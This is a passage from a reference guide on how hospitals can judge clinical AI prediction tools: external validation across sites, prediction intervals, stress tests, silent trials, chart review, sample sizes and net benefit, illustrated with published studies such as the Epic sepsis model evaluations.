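A vendor can disclose all twelve test conditions and still have tested its tool in only one place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) calls a single outside test a snapshot, because it covers one place, one period and one group of patients. A hospital needs to know which problems each kind of test can rule out and how much results vary between hospitals.

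### What each kind of test can rule out

| Evidence | What a good result makes unlikely | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test on held-out patients | The model only memorised its training patients | Anything that differs at another hospital |
| Later-period test at the same hospital | The model was already out of date | Other hospitals have different patients, equipment and practice |
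| External validation at one hospital | The model works only where its developers built it | The buyer differs from that hospital |
| External validation at many hospitals | One favourable site produced the good result | Old records are more complete than live data |
| Prospective study, following new patients | The tool fails on live data | Staff ignore the output, or act on it without helping patients |
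| Randomised trial of patient outcomes | Something else caused the improvement | The buyer differs from the trial hospitals |

Testing a tool on patients from a later period takes little effort and can reveal serious faults. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end its prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so a vendor that reported only AUROC would have missed the problem.

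*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) sorts sepsis studies into five levels in a similar order, with before-and-after comparisons just below randomised trials. Most of the 34 studies it reviewed used only past records.

The order isn't a strict ranking. A randomised trial at one hospital is the best evidence that a tool helps patients there, but a different hospital may learn less about accuracy from it than from a test on old records from 20 sites. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model on new patients but did not design the study to measure the model's effect on deaths.

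A rule that requires only "an external validation" can backfire. Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require one, researchers may report one favourable site and leave out the others. A hospital should therefore ask for all results, published or not, from every site where the vendor has tested the tool.

### Why an average across hospitals misleads

Vendors and reviewers often average the results of several outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) did this for Epic's prediction tools. For the first version of the sepsis model, the average AUROC across 11 results was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The individual results ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

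Hospitals in the same organisation can differ just as much. Epic's Deterioration Index predicts which inpatients will die or need intensive care. Across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system, its AUROC averaged 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported, but ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

A confidence interval around an average covers only uncertainty about the average. A buyer wants the range to expect at one more hospital, which statisticians call a prediction interval. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, calculate it from a random-effects model. Let Yᵢ be the AUROC measured at hospital i, Sᵢ its standard error, and μᵢ the value that a test with unlimited patients would give there. The model assumes

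Yᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, Sᵢ²) and μᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Each measurement scatters around its hospital's true value because the test had a limited number of patients. The true values also scatter around an overall mean μ, with standard deviation τ, because hospitals differ. With results from k hospitals, the approximate 95% prediction interval for a new one is

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where μ̂ and τ̂ are the estimates of μ and τ, SE is the standard error of μ̂, and t is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

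Suppose a vendor has results from eight hospitals, with a mean AUROC of 0.82, a standard error of 0.015 and a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.04. The confidence interval for the mean is 0.82 ± 1.96 × 0.015, or about 0.79 to 0.85. The prediction interval for a new hospital is 0.82 ± 2.45 × √(0.04² + 0.015²), or about 0.72 to 0.92, where 2.45 is the t value. If the buyer needs an AUROC of at least 0.75, the tool could fall short at a new hospital even though the whole confidence interval for the mean is above 0.75.

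AUROC can't go above 1, so values near the top bunch together and a bell curve fits them poorly. Snell and colleagues recommend working on the logit scale, log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), and converting the result back. In the example, this moves the interval to about 0.69 to 0.90 and implies that roughly one new hospital in ten would fall below 0.75. In their own example, a heart-disease risk score tested in 25 general practices, the interval was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale.

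More patients at the same eight hospitals would barely narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between hospitals. More hospitals help mainly by giving a better estimate of τ, which lowers the multiplier t from 4.3 with four hospitals to 2.4 with eight and 2.1 with twenty.

Patel and colleagues' 11 results for the first Epic sepsis model give a prediction interval for AUROC of about 0.49 to 0.78, calculated on the logit scale. That interval may be too narrow, because nine of the results come from one hospital network and the other two both come from Michigan. For version 2, the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study all had good AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.92, but four sites are too few to predict the result at a fifth precisely, so the interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

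The accuracy of a model's predicted risks can vary between sites even more than its ability to rank patients. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) tested eight models on 46,914 patients from 18 countries. The model that ranked patients best, the 4C Mortality Score, had a prediction interval for AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.21 to 2.39, so if the score predicted 100 deaths at a new site, the true number could plausibly be from 21 to 239. Some of the "sites" were whole countries in the middle of a pandemic, so a score for a more settled disease might vary less. A buyer should still ask for the range of calibration results as well as the range of AUROCs.

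All these intervals apply only if the buyer resembles the hospitals in the test. An interval from university hospitals with new scanners doesn't apply to a rural hospital with old ones. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUROC at the specialist centres. A community hospital should therefore look at results from other community hospitals as well as the overall interval.

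A hospital should also check that a published average applies to the product it is considering. Lee and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.913 for sepsis prediction, with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. But the 34 studies they pooled covered many different models, and nine used the same public collection of intensive-care records, so a sepsis vendor can't cite 0.913 as evidence for its own tool.

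A vendor's statisticians shouldn't be surprised by a request for this analysis, because the TRIPOD-Cluster reporting checklist, explained in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, has an item on how researchers measured differences in performance between sites.

### Stress tests with real data

Some stress tests need only data that the vendor already has. In one, a developer with data from five hospitals trains a model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats the process until each hospital has been left out once. Ordinary cross-validation instead splits all the patients at random, so every hospital supplies both training and test cases. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, compared the two methods on 103,438 heart tracings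 from five sources in China, the US and Europe. Ordinary cross-validation consistently overestimated how well a model would do on a new source. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates that were about right on average, although they varied more.

Testing a model on each hospital in turn is a hard test only if the hospitals differ. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports an AUROC of 0.769 on the data used to build a model, and 0.753 when each of four hospitals was held out in turn for testing. All four are in the same city, so the small drop is weak evidence that the model would stay accurate in another country. Each round also trains a separate model, whereas the version a vendor sells is usually trained on data from all the sites. Models with similar test scores can behave differently elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues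 showed, so the finished version still needs a test at a hospital that supplied no training data.

Worst-group results come from dividing the test patients by site, scanner, age or sex and reporting the group where the tool did worst. They can reveal a failure that an average hides, but small groups can produce bad results by chance. Suppose there are 20 groups, each with 40 patients who have the condition, and the tool's true sensitivity is 85% in every group. The lowest measured sensitivity will typically be about 75%. The buyer should name the groups in advance and ask for a confidence interval for each.

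For tools that read medical images, the vendor can test on scans from scanners that were not in the training data. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) covers 14 combinations of images, task and scanners. Performance fell in 11 of them, and the size of the fall depended on the type of imaging. A good result on CT from a new scanner therefore doesn't show that an MRI tool would stay accurate on one.

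Laboratories stain tissue differently, and a pathology model can learn the look of a slide along with the disease. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tests for this with 2,770 small image patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by its growth pattern, and the difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored. Ebbert and Della Corte ran the patches through seven foundation models, which turn each patch into a list of numbers, and used a simple classifier to assign a grade from those numbers.

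They first trained the classifier on 80% of the patches from a slide and had it grade the rest. Then they trained it on eight slides and had it grade the ninth. They also measured how often they could identify a patch's slide from the numbers, which would happen 11% of the time by chance.

| Model | Correct grade, same slide | Correct grade, new slide | Correct slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|
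| HistoEncoder | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| UNI | 77% | 52% | 85% |
| Virchow | 72% | 51% | 81% |
| Phikon | 75% | 48% | 85% |
| UNI2 | 72% | 48% | 85% |
| Virchow2 | 72% | 47% | 81% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72% | 47% | 85% |

Every model did at least 20 percentage points worse on a new slide. Four of the seven barely beat the accuracy of about 46% that a classifier would get there by always predicting "pattern 4", the most common grade. Part of the drop occurs because slides have different mixes of grades, and a classifier can use a slide's mix only if it was trained on patches from that slide.

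HistoEncoder was the best at grading new slides and also revealed the slide's identity most often. A model that can identify an image's source doesn't necessarily rely on that information, so the buyer should give more weight to accuracy on new slides.

Ebbert and Della Corte also tested the models on the original images and seven altered versions, with changes such as different staining, added noise or no colour. With all the alterations combined, accuracy on new slides fell for every model except UNI2. The benchmark can expose a model that struggles with a new patient, but all nine slides came from Radboud, a single Dutch institution, so a model that passes could still fail at a hospital with a different laboratory.

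For a risk score, the vendor can remove one input at a time and recalculate its performance. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends this kind of test, along with a planned fallback, such as using vital signs alone when clinical notes are unavailable. The pattern of missing data matters as much as the amount. Deleting blood counts at random creates gaps in all kinds of patients, but on a ward the gaps cluster among patients who have just arrived or whom doctors consider well. The vendor should therefore copy the pattern in the buyer's own records, including the delay before results arrive.

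### Simulated faults

When real data from a different scanner or camera are unavailable, developers can alter the images they have. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) simulates faults in 12 image collections covering nine types of imaging, with the faults chosen to match what goes wrong in each type. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies seven faults, including noise, changes in brightness and compression errors, at five strengths. Testing several strengths shows whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

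ModelAuditor, described in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), uses a general-purpose language model to automate such tests for image models. The user supplies a trained model and some images, describes the clinic where the model will run, and answers the language model's questions about equipment and patients. The language model then chooses performance measures and picks from a catalogue of 22 simulated faults. One copy of it proposes these choices and another criticises them. The software then runs the tests and writes a report. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50.

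Kuhn and Buettner audited a leading melanoma classifier, which they described as intended for smartphone photographs in rural clinics. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity from 59% to 47%. The audit also found that the classifier was overconfident and did best on centred, slightly magnified lesions. When they ran it on a separate collection of less carefully framed photographs, its AUROC fell by more than 15%. This drop is consistent with the audit's findings, but the photographs differed in lighting, framing and background at the same time, so we can't tell from this test which weakness mattered most.

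Someone also needs to check the written report against the numbers. The report said that under typical clinic lighting the classifier "would miss every third melanoma", but at a sensitivity of 47% it would miss more than half.

Kuhn and Buettner then retrained other models, for lymph-node slides, chest X-rays and skin lesions, on images altered in the ways the audits suggested, and tested them on real data from elsewhere. On slides from a hospital outside the training data, the original models' AUROC had dropped by 7% on average. Across the three tasks, retraining recovered only 15% to 25% of the lost performance. A hospital often can't run ModelAuditor itself, because the software needs direct access to the model, but it can ask the vendor to run it and share the full results.

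Such tests help a buyer only if simulated faults predict real drops in performance. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between how well models that analyse street scenes coped with simulated faults and how well they coped with real photographs taken in bad weather or darkness. The paper concludes that developers don't need to collect real images of such conditions.

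That conclusion is too strong for a hospital to rely on. The same correlation might not hold for scanners and stains. A correlation can also show which models cope better without showing how much performance each will lose. If every model lost 5 points in simulation and 20 in the clinic, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulation would understate the loss by 15 points.

Stress tests that alter an image's pixels cannot simulate differences between hospitals that have nothing to do with the image, such as treating patients earlier or defining pneumonia differently. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that even a large catalogue of simulated shifts cannot be exhaustive. Passing a stress test is therefore only weak evidence that a tool will work, though failing one is a good reason to reject the tool or ask for a correction.

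### What to require for low-, medium- and high-risk uses

The proposal below is based on the Health Sector Coordinating Council's grades of harm, with "high" and "critical" combined into one level. It matches each level of risk to the kinds of evidence described above.

| Risk | Example | Evidence from elsewhere | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: errors do little harm and are easy to correct | Choosing which patients get a reminder about an appointment | Internal test and later-period test | Results for patient groups named by the buyer |
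| Medium: a clinician decides, with time to disagree | A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to check the patient | External validation at several hospitals, at least one of them like the buyer; a prospective study | The same, plus missing inputs or unfamiliar equipment |
| High: the tool drives triage, or acts with no clinician's review | Moving scans down the reading list; reporting scans as normal without a radiologist | External validation at about eight or more hospitals, with a prediction interval; a prospective study; a randomised trial if the tool replaces a clinician's review | The same, plus simulated versions of faults the buyer expects |

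The minimum for low-risk tools is close to what some reviewers already apply. When applying PROBAST+AI, *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening* (Somerville, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) rated a study at high risk of bias if it claimed a model was ready for use without testing it on later patients or at another site.

Low-risk tools can still perform worse than their developers report. Epic reports an AUROC of 0.77 for its model that predicts missed appointments, but the AUROC was 0.58 and 0.65 in the two outside tests in Patel and colleagues' review. If a hospital uses the score only to choose which patients to remind, wrong predictions lead to some wasted calls and missed appointments, and the hospital can drop the tool if it doesn't help.

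For medium- and high-risk tools, each outside test also needs enough patients with the condition. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two groups, those with the condition and those without. The reporting guideline DECIDE-AI can help the buyer judge early clinical studies of a tool in use, and CONSORT-AI can do the same for randomised trials.

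Few vendors could meet the high-risk requirements today. Trials are slow and expensive, and the vendor may have replaced the tested version by the time the results appear. A hospital that wants to use a tool that hasn't been tested in a trial can keep a clinician reviewing its output, which moves many uses into the medium tier. This works only if the clinician has the time and information to catch the tool's mistakes. For example, a triage tool remains risky even if a radiologist eventually reads every scan, because an urgent scan may already have waited too long.

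Requiring many test sites also favours large companies, because a new vendor can't collect results from eight hospitals until some hospitals agree to try its product. One solution is for a hospital to test the tool with its output hidden from clinicians, and to pay only if the tool later passes. The vendor gets its evidence and the hospital's patients face little risk, although the hospital still has to provide staff and data.

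Outside evidence is useful even to a hospital that plans to test the tool on its own patients. Reading it takes little time and can eliminate a weak product before anyone pays to install it. It also gives some idea of how the tool responds to change, which matters because the hospital's own patients, scanners and practice will change after the purchase. But outside evidence can't replace the local test. Van Calster and colleagues imagine a model with good, consistent results at dozens of varied sites, and conclude that even those results couldn't guarantee that it would work at the next one.

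## How can a hospital test the tool on its own patients?

A hospital can run a tool on the records of past patients, and then on current patients with the output hidden from clinicians. Both tests are forms of local validation, and the second is called a silent trial. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what the tool must achieve, and find out afterwards which patients had the condition. This work is often harder than running the software.

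### Freeze the tool and set the pass criteria

The hospital has to use the same version of the tool for the whole test. That includes the model, the threshold, the links between local chart entries and the tool's inputs, and any rule that silences repeat alerts. If the vendor updates the model halfway through a silent trial, the hospital has two short trials instead of one long one. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe reusable software for silent trials of pathology tools. The software stores the model's name and version with every slide and logs each failure, so staff can work out which cases the tool scored and which it never received.

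The hospital then defines the outcome and decides which predictions count. For a sepsis tool, it might use the Sepsis-3 definition and count only alerts that come before the first sign of treatment. That choice can determine the test's result, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan.

The vendor's threshold may not suit local patients, since the four health systems that tested version 2 of Epic's model needed different thresholds. A hospital that sets its own threshold should choose it on one group of patients and test it on a later group, because any threshold looks better than it is on the patients used to choose it.

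Retraining a tool on local data can improve it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* uses data from Maryland and Florida to compare models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. A model from the federal Medicare agency did poorly in both states, but much better once retrained on local data. A hospital that retrains a model also needs to test it on patients whose data were not used in the retraining.

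The hospital should put its pass criteria in writing before anyone sees a result. For a sepsis alert, it might require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 75%, nurses to get no more than five alerts a day, and the tool to do better than the screening already in use. A committee that sees the results first can easily call them good enough, especially if the hospital has already paid for the installation. The hospital can make these criteria legally binding by including them in the contract. Tools that draft text need different criteria.

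If the hospital runs the silent trial as research, its ethics board has to approve it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that US boards can usually review such a study quickly, but must also decide formally whether the tool is a medical device.

### What past records miss

To test the tool on past records, the hospital takes every eligible patient from a recent period, leaving out anyone whose data went into training or local retraining. It then reconstructs the data the tool would have had at each point in the stay. Staff sometimes enter vital signs late and backdate them, so the reconstruction should use the time each entry reached the system, not the time written on it. A few years of records can supply hundreds of cases, and the outcomes are already known.

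But a database of past records is tidier than a live data feed. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford's software for running models inside its record system, lists two faults that a silent trial can reveal. The hospital's data sources may be wrongly connected to the tool, or the earlier test on past records may have excluded patients based on information that wasn't available at the time of the prediction. For example, a test might leave out everyone who went home within three days, but on the first day of a stay nobody knows which patients those will be.

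| Problem | Test on past records | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses more local cases than the vendor reported | Can show it quickly | Can show it, but may take a year |
| The tool does badly in a small group of patients | Can show it if the records cover several years | Rarely has enough cases |
| Inputs arrive late, or the data feed stops | Usually misses it | Shows it within days or weeks |
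| The test excluded patients for reasons known only later | Misses it | Shows it |
| Care has changed since the records were made | Misses it | Shows it |
| Staff ignore the alerts, or act on them without helping patients | Misses it | Misses it |

A silent trial therefore tests a tool on new patients but does not show whether it benefits them. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against taking the word "prospective" as evidence that a tool helped patients when it only ran alongside their care.

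### Three silent trials

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of test. The study, at the University of Michigan, tested a model that predicts which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. The model had an AUROC of 0.778 on records from 2019–20 and 0.767 in a silent trial in 2020–21, when it ran every day for almost a year without clinicians seeing the scores.

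To find out why the AUROC fell, the researchers waited until the trial was over, extracted the same patients' data again from the hospital's research database, and ran the model on this tidier version. The AUROC was then 0.783. So the year's changes in patients and care had not lowered it (0.778 to 0.783), and the live data feed accounted for the whole drop (0.783 to 0.767). These differences could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the overall drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056. But the method is useful to any hospital, because its own staff can repair a faulty feed.

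The live data feed failed on 10 of 356 days. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live data and the later extract, and 20% differed more than 1% of the time. In the first half of the trial, replacing only the live medication histories with the later ones raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

The tool's predicted risks were a bigger problem than its ranking of patients. Ötles and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. The score was 0.163 on the older records and 0.189 in the trial, and Ötles and colleagues describe the calibration as fair. But only about 0.6% of patients in the older records had the infection, so predicting 0.6% for everyone would have scored about 0.006. The predicted risks might help staff rank patients,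 but they are too inaccurate to use as probabilities.

The largest published drop was in a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. According to *The silent trial*, its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, when the hospital ran it on new patients without using its predictions in their care. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in how often each side was blocked, and that their images were in a different format. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

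In the third example, Campanella and colleagues used their software to run silent trials at Mount Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Technical University of Munich. The tool they tested, EAGLE, predicts from ordinary stained slides of lung cancer whether the tumour has an EGFR gene mutation. The paper gives no accuracy figures, but it shows that the same software can run silent trials in hospitals with different record systems and computers. Each hospital still had to build and check its own data connections.

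Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, few for a field with hundreds of products on sale. Researchers also disagree on how to run them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by the university's researchers found huge variation in methods and measures.

A hospital that has already done a large test on past records could use the Michigan method to run a silent trial shorter than a year. It runs the tool live for a month or two, extracts the same patients' data again afterwards, and compares the two sets of scores. This comparison doesn't require outcomes. If the scores nearly always agree, the accuracy measured on recent past records should carry over. If they don't, the hospital can start by checking the patients whose scores differ most. At Michigan,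 46 encounters had scores that differed by more than 0.5, and in 41 of them the feed had failed on many days.

### Who really had the condition?

Hospitals already record some outcomes, such as length of stay, so they can check a tool's predictions of them without collecting extra data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test of this kind at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. Researchers ran a model silently on 1,052 heart patients over six months to predict how long each would stay, then compared its predictions with the actual stays.

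Diagnoses are harder to establish because a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. At Michigan, clinicians sent stool samples when they suspected the infection, so a patient whom nobody suspected counted as uninfected. If the tool had correctly flagged such a patient, the flag would have counted as a false alert.

For conditions whose diagnosis depends on judgement, such as sepsis, two clinicians should review each chart separately without seeing the tool's score, and a third should settle disagreements. Knowing that the tool raised an alert may lead a reviewer to diagnose sepsis in a doubtful chart. The hospital should also report how often the first two clinicians agreed. If they disagree on one chart in five, an apparent sensitivity of 80% reflects the reviewers' judgement as much as the tool's accuracy.

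Reviewing every chart takes too long, but reviewing only the patients the tool flagged makes it look far better than it is, because the review leaves out the cases it missed. Suppose a hospital has 12,300 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, and a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The tool would flag about 1,400 patients, including 197 of the 246 with sepsis. A review of only those patients would find none of the 49 missed cases, so the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

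| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 197 | 49 | 246 |
| No sepsis | 1,205 | 10,849 | 12,054 |
| Total | 1,402 | 10,898 | 12,300 |

Reviewers who check only the 1,402 flagged patients find 197 cases and none of the 49 that the tool missed, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If ordinary care reveals half of the missed cases, sensitivity appears to be 89%. The positive predictive value of 14% (197 of 1,402) is correct either way.

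A hospital can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients and weighting each case found by the number of unflagged patients each reviewed chart represents. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 10,898 unflagged charts and find five cases, each stands for about 11 patients. The estimated number of missed cases is then 54, and the estimated sensitivity is 197 / 251, or 78%. Because the estimate of missed cases is based on only five found in the sample, the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from roughly 61% to 92%.

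A hospital can narrow the interval without reading more charts by sampling more heavily from groups where missed cases are likely, such as patients who scored just below the threshold and those who later received antibiotics or went to intensive care. The analyst then weights each group to correct for the uneven sampling.

The plan should also cover what to do when a reviewer finds a patient with untreated sepsis still on the ward. The reviewer has to tell the doctors, but the hospital can keep that patient in the results by using the tool's score from before the reviewer did so.

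### Alerts per day, calibration and net benefit

The test report should give the tool's sensitivity at the chosen threshold, with its confidence interval, and the number of alerts per day. In the invented hospital, the tool flags 1,402 patients a year, or 3.8 a day, of which 3.3 are false alarms. If the tool can alert more than once for the same patient, the daily number of alerts is higher, and the hospital should count every alert that a nurse would have received.

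Calibration takes two numbers. Let p be the tool's predicted risk for a patient and Y the outcome. The analyst fits the equation

logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, with b = 0.7 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a real risk of 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 2% have a real risk of 6%. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means the tool overestimates risk overall.

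Chauhan (2026), in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, gives the example of a tool built at a site where 20% of patients deteriorate and used at one where 4% do. If nothing else differs, the odds of deterioration are six times lower at the new site, and the intercept is log(1/6), or −1.79. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% then has a real risk of 14%. The hospital can correct this by subtracting 1.79 from the logit of every prediction. Chauhan, a family physician and former company executive, adds that a model's ranking of patients tends to carry over between health systems. But the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely in outside tests, so buyers shouldn't count on that.

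None of these figures tells a hospital whether the cases caught are worth the false alerts. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and N the number of patients. The hospital wants staff to act when a patient's predicted risk is above the threshold t, which reflects how many unnecessary checks the hospital would accept to find one case. At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out the benefit of finding one case.

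In the invented hospital, if the tool alerts at a predicted risk of 10% or higher, its net benefit is 197/12,300 − (1,205/12,300) × 1/9 = 0.0051. That is equivalent to finding 63 cases a year with no false alerts. The tool does better than alerting on nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or on everyone, which has a net benefit of −0.089. The hospital can use the same patients to calculate the net benefit of what the nurses do now, which the tool should also beat.

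The result depends on how many unnecessary checks the nurses would accept to find one case. If they would accept only five, the result is 197 cases found minus 1,205/5, or −44, and the hospital would be better off without alerts at this setting. The ward's clinicians should therefore agree on the acceptable number of unnecessary checks per case before the test, along with the other criteria.

### How many cases are enough?

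The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition. To estimate a sensitivity S to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246. At a prevalence of 2%, the hospital has to include 246 / 0.02 = 12,300 encounters to find them. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give this formula along with similar ones for other measures, and suggest a confidence interval no more than 10 points wide. The same 12,300 encounters would fix the specificity to within about half a point, so it is nearly always the cases that run short.

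Subgroups have even fewer cases. If a tenth of the 246 cases are in patients over 85, that group has only about 25, and the tool's sensitivity in it can be estimated only to within 16 percentage points. Michigan's silent trial lasted almost a year in a hospital with more than 1,000 beds and included 26,864 encounters, but it had only 188 cases. At that rate, reaching 246 cases would have taken about 35,000 encounters.

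The common rule of thumb, 100 to 200 cases, is a rough guide at best. With 100 cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of 8 percentage points. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) object that such rules ignore the model and the setting, since precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the tests. A test this small could lead a hospital to reject a good tool or accept a bad one.

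Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the number of patients needed for each performance measure, then using the largest number. In one of their examples, a model that predicts the intensity of back pain, 184 patients were enough to check whether predictions were right on average, but 886 were needed to estimate how much of the variation in pain the model explained. Their free software, pmvalsampsize, does these calculations. The user has to enter the expected prevalence, the expected performance and the spread of predicted risks, which the vendor should be able to provide.

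A precise estimate still doesn't guarantee that a good tool will pass. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 75%. With 246 cases the margin is 5 points, so the tool has to score at least 80% in the test. A tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% will do that only about half the time. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, treat this as a separate problem, in which the test must be large enough to tell the tool's performance from a target value. For a 90% chance of passing, the calculation is

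n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 670 cases

or about 33,500 encounters at a prevalence of 2%. Here 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time.

The table gives the approximate chance of passing under two rules.

| Rule | Cases | True sensitivity 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured sensitivity is at least 75% | 246 | 4% | 50% | 98% | Over 99% |
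| Lower end of the interval is at least 75% | 246 | Under 1% | 4% | 50% | 99% |
| Lower end of the interval is at least 75% | 670 | Under 1% | 3% | 90% | Over 99% |

The looser rule is easier for vendors to meet, but it passes half of all tools whose true accuracy is exactly the minimum. The stricter rule protects patients better, but it rejects many decent tools unless the test is large. The looser rule may be reasonable for a sepsis alert that supplements what nurses already do, while a tool that clears scans without a radiologist should have to meet the stricter one.

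A hospital can also plan to extend the trial once if the result is unclear. It shouldn't check the results every month and stop the first time the tool passes, because each check gives a weak tool another chance to pass by luck.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Outcomes take time to collect, so data scientists have looked for warning signs in a tool's inputs and scores alone. One method is to train a separate classifier to tell the vendor's patients from the hospital's. Its AUROC on held-out patients will be about 0.5 if the two groups look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. The inputs the classifier relies on most show how the groups differ, for example in age or how often a blood test is missing.

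The classifier can also help predict local performance. Its output gives each of the vendor's test patients a weight,

w(x) = [P(local | x) / P(vendor | x)] × (number of vendor patients / number of local patients)

which is large for patients who resemble the hospital's own. Recalculating the tool's sensitivity with these weights shows what to expect from the local mix of patients.

A classifier detects harmless differences as readily as harmful ones. It may be able to tell two hospitals apart almost perfectly, as Zech and colleagues found with X-rays, but that doesn't show whether the tool will fail. Separating patients this well also makes the weights useless, because almost none of the vendor's patients resemble the local ones. The hospital also needs the vendor's patient data, which privacy rules or the vendor may prevent it from getting.

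A simpler version compares the inputs one at a time. Between Michigan's two years, 116 of the 8,070 inputs changed by more than chance would explain. Over the same period, the AUROC barely changed, but the Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.186. A hospital could not have predicted either result from the number of inputs that changed.

Another method estimates performance from the tool's own predicted risks. In the example of 1,000 inpatients at the start of this reference, the predicted risks of the 150 patients above the threshold add up to 70 expected cases, and those of the other 850 add up to 37. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 70 / 107, or 65%, and the estimated positive predictive value is 70 / 150, or 47%. Both estimates are close to the true figures here, which were 63% and 42%.

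The estimate does well because the predictions were nearly right, but whether they are right is what a local test is supposed to find out. Suppose a second hospital treats patients so early that the same readings carry half the risk. The inputs and scores don't change, so the estimated positive predictive value is still 47%, but only 21% of alerts are correct. The classifier would also find no difference between the two hospitals, because only outcomes reveal a change in P(Y|X), the link between inputs and outcome. A hospital can use these checks to decide where to look first or when to repeat a full test, but not to approve a tool.

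### How many hospitals test their tools?

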